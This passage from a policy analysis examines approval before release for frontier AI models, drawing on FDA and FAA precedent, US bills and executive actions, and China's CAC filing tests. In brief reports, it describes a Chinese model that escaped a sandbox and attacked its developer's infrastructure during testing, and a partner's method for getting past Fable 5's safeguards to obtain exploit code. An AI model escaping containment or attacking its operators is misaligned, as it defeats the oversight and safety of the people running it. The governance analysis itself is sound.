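A deadline can shift the burden back to the regulator if the product may be released once the deadline passes. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to block a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, when it also began to require proof that drugs worked. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a proposal for compulsory federal testing of AI models before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the testing agency's staffing. The law could instead require the regulator to approve or refuse by the deadline, and allow a court to order a decision if it did neither.

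According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid the release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In its first year, the programme would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences.

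### The standard for approval

An approval decision needs requirements that someone can check. The FAA requires that a twin-engine airliner still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. It also requires emergency lights to work for ten minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has unusual features, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did for the Airbus A380, which had 32.

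Salvador wants AI requirements to be testable, specific and, taken together, complete. The first two are possible for some risks, since a regulator could, for example, set a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of questions. Completeness is much harder, and Salvador considers it one of the problems that could make the whole approach fail. Dangers can combine in unexpected ways, and regulators tend to assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one. Salvador credits Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which examines the pitfalls of approval regulation, with applying this second point to AI.

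Regulators could start with broad principles and replace them with exact rules as they learned more. This would let them respond to a danger that no existing test measured. It would also give officials more freedom to treat two similar companies differently.

A regulator could approve a model in stages, before all the evidence exists, as the FDA does with drug trials. A drug company tests a medicine on a few people before testing it on thousands, and uses the results of each phase to design the next. Heron's developer could similarly offer the model to 1,000 vetted users, then to 100,000 customers, and finally to everyone. Each stage would show how people used the model. But the early users would not represent attackers well, because attackers might wait for the public release before revealing what they had found.

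### Conditions, renewals and changes

Salvador's release permission comes with conditions, which could specify who may use the model, which filters must stay on, how the company monitors misuse, and how it would shut the model down. Inspectors would check that the company followed these conditions. Belfield suggests enforcing licences by stopping companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

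The hardest breach to detect may be a company secretly using a stronger model than the one it submitted, or using an unapproved model internally. Salvador ranks this among the most serious problems. Outsiders can notice an enormous training run from the amount of hardware it uses, but an employee who runs a different model on the company's own servers leaves much less evidence.

A licence can last indefinitely or expire. Initial operating licences for American nuclear plants last up to 40 years. Salvador sees no need to renew AI licences regularly, but would require repeated tests while a model stayed in use, because new software can make an old model more capable. An expiry date would add some protection, since an understaffed regulator could postpone a test but could not ignore an expired licence. But it would also create much routine work for the company's lawyers and the regulator on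 models that few people still used.

Changes are a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. If a developer fine-tuned Heron during the review, Salvador would make the developer repeat a representative sample of the tests. After approval, a developer could fix a weakness while the model stayed available, but would have to tell the regulator. This is sensible because requiring permission for every repair would leave users exposed to known flaws.

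Small changes can also add up. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. If Heron's regulator compared each version only with the one before, ten modest changes could produce a very different model that nobody had examined as a whole. The regulator should therefore also compare each new version with the last one it tested fully.

### Slow reviews and fast progress

On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task that AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts a task length as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, growth during a review is:

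growth = 2^(months of review ÷ 3.6)

The FDA takes up to 30 days to review an application for a phase of trials, and six to ten months to decide whether to approve a finished drug. The length of tasks that the best new models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.2 during a 30-day review, 3.2 during a six-month review and 7 during a ten-month review. If Heron could complete 20-hour tasks when its developer applied for a licence, the best new models might complete 24-hour tasks after 30 days and 137-hour tasks after ten months.

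A drug-style review could therefore leave the public using models far behind those inside AI companies. Tests written at the start of a review might also be too easy for the next model by the time the review ends. Rule-making has the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write their first rules for safety frameworks, during which the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly triple. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes this mismatch between the speed of agencies and the speed of AI progress as one of the main obstacles to licensing.

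Heron's weights stay the same while it waits, so the calculation does not show that Heron itself becomes more dangerous. It also doesn't show that risk grows in proportion to task length. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can work seven times as long may be no better at helping someone grow a virus. The trend could also slow down or speed up. A constant ten-month delay would give the public each model ten months later but would not by itself slow the rate of progress, though companies might invest less if they had to wait longer for revenue.

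The regulator's workload would depend on how often developers apply. Salvador assumed in 2024 that each company would produce a new generation every one to two years. But GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's flagship in mid-June 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), and the company opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. If Heron's developer submitted a new version every two months, a ten-month review would leave five versions waiting at once, and five such companies would have 25 waiting. If the review took 30 days, the regulator would have two or three models from those five companies to examine at a time.

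A regulator could shorten the wait by reviewing the model during training, as Salvador proposes, and checking each result as it arrives. It could also review small updates more quickly than new models. These measures would make a review of a few weeks plausible for a developer the regulator already knew, but they would not help much if a test revealed a danger that took months to understand.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

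Licensing laws also need a way to withdraw permission. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how this might work, although it does not create a licence. Developers could release models without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could step in if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger on the scale that the Illinois act also treats as catastrophic.

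The Secretary could suspend a model completely or restrict certain users, purposes or ways of offering it. An order could also cover training and internal use. There are two stages.

- A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The developer must first have a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
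- A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding from the facts at that time.

Suppose Heron's developer receives a provisional order on March 1. It has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires on April 15. If the final order comes on April 14, it runs until July 13. The developer can apply to end it sooner, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

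At the hearing, the government must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the same department issues the order and judges it.

A court generally can't review an order until it becomes final, though the developer can challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case. It can overturn a final order if the Secretary acted unlawfully or without a reasonable basis, but not merely because it would have chosen differently. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A company could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. That is a heavy loss if the government is wrong, but it may be justified if a model is helping someone build a weapon.

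Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation for each day it continued, and people who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The government can use these powers only after it finds a danger. A licence requires the developer to look for dangers first, so the powers and the licence would work best together.

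### Why nobody can recall released weights

After the 1937 poisonings, the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to find the medicine. They could trace the shipments, and once they seized a bottle, nobody could drink from it. They eventually recovered the remaining 234 gallons.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. If 10,000 people have downloaded Heron and officials persuade 9,999 of them to delete it, the remaining person can put it back online.

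The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover altered versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the model and worked alone would not be bound, and any American law would be hard to enforce against such a person abroad.

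Nearly all the controls in a licence for open weights have to apply before release. The regulator should require separate permission to publish the weights, even if it has already approved a hosted version. It should also test the model with its safeguards removed. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this need by treating the release of weights as a substantial modification, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

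### The case for licensing

The main argument for a licence is that some harms are too large or too permanent to deal with afterwards. A fine cannot bring back the victims of a biological attack or retrieve a published file. Critics can reply that a licence prevents harm only if the tests find the danger, and current tests often miss it. That is a good reason for caution about how much protection a licence would give, but it is also a reason against releasing the model on the strength of the same tests.

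A licence also makes AI companies reveal information about their models. They know far more about these models than officials do, and otherwise have little reason to share bad news. If a company cannot earn money from a model until it has produced convincing evidence that it is safe, it has a reason to pay for better tests. However, the company may instead pay for tests that make the model look safe, as Volkswagen paid for devices that made its cars look clean in emissions tests. A regulator can reduce this risk by repeating the tests independently, but it needs its own experts to do so.

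Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has also supported a power to block models. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, Amodei wrote, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", as quoted in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) reports that he compared this with aviation, where the government can stop an unsafe aircraft from taking off.

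Amodei's proposal could be weaker than a full licence because a government with a veto can let a model go on sale by doing nothing, whereas a licensing authority has to approve it. The aviation comparison also assumes that people agree on what makes a model unsafe, which they do not yet. And Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than a new competitor. These objections do not make the argument wrong, and the proposal would constrain Anthropic too, since its own models would face the same veto.

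### The case against it

The most obvious drawback of a licence is delay. People who could have used a better model for medical research or software repairs would have to wait, and foreign developers might gain customers in the meantime. Salvador treats the effect on America's lead in AI as one of the most serious difficulties. Reviewing models during training would shorten the delay, as would exempting models clearly weaker than those already on sale. The remaining delay is worth accepting only for models that could plausibly cause very large harm.

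Licences can also protect established companies from competition. Salvador thinks this is manageable while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, since any firm that can afford to train one can afford an application. But he projected in 2024 that matching the abilities of a model trained at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million. Dangerous models trained with fewer operations would then escape review unless the regulator lowered the threshold. Lowering it would require many small firms to get licences, and the regulator might be unable to examine them all properly. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for small applicants, which would help them pay for applications but wouldn't reduce the regulator's workload.

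Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Money could contribute to this. At the FDA, company fees paid for $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. A shortage of expertise could matter even more for AI, because only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, and officials might hope for jobs at the companies they license. A fixed levy, limits on moving between the regulator and the industry, and published reasons for decisions would reduce the pressure. Letting companies choose their own auditors makes the auditors similarly dependent on them, with fewer of these protections.

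Political abuse may be the most worrying objection, because an official who can keep a product off the market can punish a company for its politics or help a favoured rival. Amodei's essay asked for protection against this. Two days after it appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its models. Rozenshtein criticises the order for lacking any standard and argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. The episode shows how a government might misuse a licence, but also that a government without a licensing law can still stop a model, with fewer rules to restrain it.

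The FRONTIER Act tries to close off such alternatives. According to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. An official could still try to avoid the limits by giving a different reason, such as trade or ordinary national security.

### Free speech

In the United States, a licence could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software. A federal court agreed that the rule restrained his speech, because he had written his encryption program partly to share ideas with other researchers.

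Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, since people read and discuss them. They think courts are less likely to protect weights, because weights are machine instructions and nobody reads them as an expression of ideas. Text that a person creates with a chatbot would probably count as that person's speech. The Supreme Court has settled none of these questions, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection.

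The purpose of a test could decide how strictly a court judged it. A rule that a chatbot must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of speech, unlike a rule about how a company secures its model's weights. The government would therefore have to show that the chatbot rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think the government could show this. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A rule that made chatbots avoid criticising the government would have little chance in court.

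If a court treated an AI licence as a restraint on speech, the law would need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with the FDA's approach, in which the applicant must prove that its product is safe. Congress could try to combine the two by making the developer supply the results of specified tests and making the government prove in court which requirement the model failed. Officials could then refuse a licence over a failed or missing test, but would find it hard to refuse one over a danger that no test yet measured.

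## China's approval of chatbots before public release

Approval before release is already routine in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs a national filing system that works as a licence. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). But the filing tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, and reveal little about what the model could help someone do.

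### Which services need approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development or internal tools, so a bank would have to file before offering a chatbot to its customers, but not before giving one to its own analysts.

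The filing duty applies to public services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). These are services that could influence what many people think or help them organise. An open-ended chatbot easily fits this description, but a program that only removes noise from recordings probably does not.

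The Measures regulate services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights may not need to file, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights must file. The 2024 technical rules also required such a company to use a base model already on file with the regulator.

### From self-assessment to the published list

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer tests its model and training data and writes an assessment report.
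2. It submits the report and other documents to the CAC's local office.
3. Officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. If the national CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
5. The developer displays the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

A product that calls a model already on file goes through a lighter procedure. If a travel agency built a booking assistant on Heron, and Heron's developer had already completed a filing, the agency would only have to register the assistant with the local office. By the end of October 2026, local offices had registered 955 such products.

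TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the standard for the developer's assessment, according to SESEC. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lets developers do the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm. If they do it themselves, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Developers in China therefore need permission but not an independent auditor, the reverse of what Illinois will require.

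The developer marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. It can still submit its report if it misses some requirements, but it must explain why and, where its measures have fallen short, how it plans to improve them. Officials therefore use the pass marks to guide their decision but are not bound by them.

### The tests and their pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over most of the 2024 tests on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives the full text, including these minimum samples and results:

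| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
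| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

Developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. They update the question banks every month. Before training on a website or other source, they check a sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

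A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers. The standard also applies the pass mark to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed or changed an answer.

The result has a margin of error because the developer tests only a sample of possible questions. If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the 95% margin is:

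1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The model's true pass rate could therefore plausibly be between 88.1% and 91.9%. A model with a true rate of 89% would reach 900 good answers about one time in six. Officials would need about 916 good answers to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%, but the standard does not require this. However, the model must pass twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, which makes a lucky pass less likely.

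How developers choose questions probably matters more than the margin of error. They write the question banks themselves, so a company can make its test easy while still covering every required topic. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not clearly require new questions for the final test. The model may therefore have already learned the answers.

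An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. It could fail every question on four such subjects and still score about 90%.

### Political content

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

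- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining social stability, and promoting terrorism or pornography.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five concern business, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation and health.
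- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

Many governments would recognise most of these risks. The political ones give officials wide discretion, because "harming the national image" could describe an accurate answer about a famine or a crackdown. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks, including harm to the national image, but only 20 on each of the others, including privacy.

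To pass, a chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of the test questions it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The rule protects users from chatbots that are too cautious to be useful, but it also pushes developers to train models to give answers that officials will accept. Such answers can influence users more than refusals do, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

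The sampling method is politically neutral, so another country could use it to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm or leak private information. But the Chinese system shows how easily a government can add censorship to a safety test, especially when officials ask some of the questions in secret and do not publish the results.

### Severe risks

American and European rules for frontier models concentrate on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. The 2024 Chinese document also told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and consider whether a model could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard omits them from its main requirements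 and list of risks.

Some questions about weapons might come up under terrorism or other illegal content. Even then, a refusal would count as a safe answer, and nobody would have to remove the model's safeguards to find out what it knew. The checks on training data are also poor at finding rare dangers. If one document in a million explained how to make a nerve agent, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including one. The 2025 standard requires developers to look for backdoors, but this does not measure dangerous skills either.

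The tests in the table do not check for abilities like those MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found in its M4 model, so the public depended on the company to look for them. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that during MiniMax's testing, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some of these capabilities from the public version and planned to offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, published its own policy on systemic risk at about the same time.

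Chinese authorities have begun to pay more attention to dangers such as loss of control and the use of AI in biology. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had warned about both. The same month, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework extended its guidance to AI agents and open-source models (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). China is also preparing standards that would cover AI from development to deployment and address loss of human control, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them. If these standards include capability tests, and the CAC makes passing them a condition of filing, the system could cover much of what the American and European rules do.

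### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China has extended the system to new kinds of product, including AI services that run on a phone. The CAC announced the first seven filings for these services in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A company cannot easily filter answers on its own servers if the phone generates them, so the 2025 standard requires a filter on the device. The phone must also download new keywords and safety updates when it goes online.

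Rules on AI companions took effect the same month. They require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The CAC's list for September and October included one of these human-like services.

An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, includes a clause on AI safety and development (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2025). A Supreme People's Court opinion makes providers of AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that the duty of care is greater for more autonomous systems. A provider might use its assessment report as evidence that it took care, which would give it another reason to file.

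The government has also started to control how models leave the country. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including methods for training large models. About a week later, Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad. The proposed controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

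This registration comes before publication, which is the right time to control open weights, but its purpose appears to be to keep valuable technology in China. The published accounts do not mention any test of what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

### Approval at scale

The number of filings has grown quickly. The CAC accepted 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The average for 2025 was 37 a month. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133, or about 67 a month.

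The CAC does not announce how long filings take or how many it refuses. At the recent pace, if reviews took three months on average, about 200 services would be under review at any time. Officials may also send a weak filing back for more work instead of formally refusing it, which would look to the public like a slow review.

Mills reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China punished the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Merits & Tree reports that authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a wider campaign. That is over six times the number of services and products on the national and local lists at the end of October. The figure doesn't show how many of the 14,000 should have filed, but it suggests that approval before release has not replaced enforcement afterwards.

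China's developers have kept releasing competitive models while the system was in force, which weakens the argument that a government could never approve chatbots fast enough. But officials can handle so many filings partly because developers do most of the testing, and because checking answers against a list takes less skill than finding out whether a model can help make a weapon. The system also requires less after an update. The 2025 standard requires developers to repeat their own assessment after an important change, and the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October. A licence based on dangerous capabilities would need more work on each model, though it could apply to far fewer of them.

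It is much harder to tell whether the system makes chatbots safer. The CAC publishes no test scores, so outsiders cannot see whether services barely pass or improve over time. Researchers could put the same questions to an approved chatbot and to the downloadable version of its model. Any difference would show the combined effect of the company's filters and instructions, but the company might have added these even without the filing rules. Comparing models before and after officials asked for changes would give better evidence, but only the regulator and the developers have the records needed to do this.

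## How the United States came to review models before release

Federal officials in the United States were influencing which models companies released, and when, before they had finished any rules for doing so, whereas China wrote its rules for approving chatbots before applying them. This was an abrupt change from the Trump administration's first day in office in 2025, when it cancelled a requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety test results.

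### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. It had found thousands of serious software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and could combine several previously unknown ones into a single attack. Earlier models could find flaws but struggled to tell whether anyone could exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger.

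The White House first considered something close to a licence. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that risky models might be released to the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). By May 21 the plan had become voluntary and gave federal agencies up to 90 days to test a model. President Trump called off the signing that day, while some of the invited executives were still travelling to Washington. He said he worried that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

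On June 2, Trump signed a shorter version without a ceremony. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until August 1 to build the classified test of hacking ability that decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
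- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

The order's clause disclaiming compulsory licensing protects companies less than it seems to. The clause applies only to the section on model reviews. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, so an agency could still use an older law to restrict a model. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

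The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find a danger. Storing sensitive details of many models on federal computers would also create a target for spies. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, at first called the order a step in the right direction, but he worried about the power it gave the director of the National Security Agency, who decides which models are covered. The director could use this power against companies in dispute with the government, as Anthropic then was in its court fight with the Pentagon.

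About a week after the signing, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

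### The export-control letter

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it to defend their systems. The company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

The letter ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

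The government did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

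How well the export rules fit depends on what the government was trying to control. They fit model weights best, because weights are a technology that someone could carry abroad. That would justify keeping the weights from Anthropic's foreign employees, but it would not justify cutting off foreign customers, because people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. Using software remotely has not traditionally counted as an export, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to change that. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would probably have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

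David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that this had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

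Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more evidence for the company's side. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, the reported method gave an attacker nothing new. They do not show what a more persistent attacker could have got from Fable by developing the method further. The government has published no technical account to compare them with.

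Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks resolving the dispute. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

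The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, which could cover almost anything.

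Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for the tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
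- how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first of these. With an agreed scale, the two sides might have seen what they needed to settle before the government sent its letter.

### GPT-5.6 and the July clearance

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos. According to the same report, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

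OpenAI agreed, and began a limited release on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback, and that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

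CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the decision the same way. The White House objected to this description. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

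The limited release lasted 13 days, far less than a drug-style review would take. Officials and engineers worked together directly, so they could deal with problems as they came up. But nobody outside the talks could tell what OpenAI had to show, or whether another company would have faced the same requirements.

### A framework that nobody has published

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Three days later, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials said they would not publish the framework.

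The executive order and press reports give some idea of what the framework contains. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it should set the rules for early government access, including how officials protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. Semafor's sources expected it to resemble the reviews already under way. Officials discussed open-weight models at the briefing, but it is not known what they decided. It is also unclear who can become a trusted partner and whether any foreign government qualifies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in October.

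It makes sense to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing it could reveal which attacks worry the government most and help developers train their models to get a particular score. That is not a reason to keep the procedure secret, since an examination board can publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal without revealing its questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

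Secrecy may also weaken the framework because companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Suppose Heron's developer missed the briefing. It can ask the government whether Heron is covered, but it can't read the rules first to see what it would be agreeing to.

### The accord and its auditors

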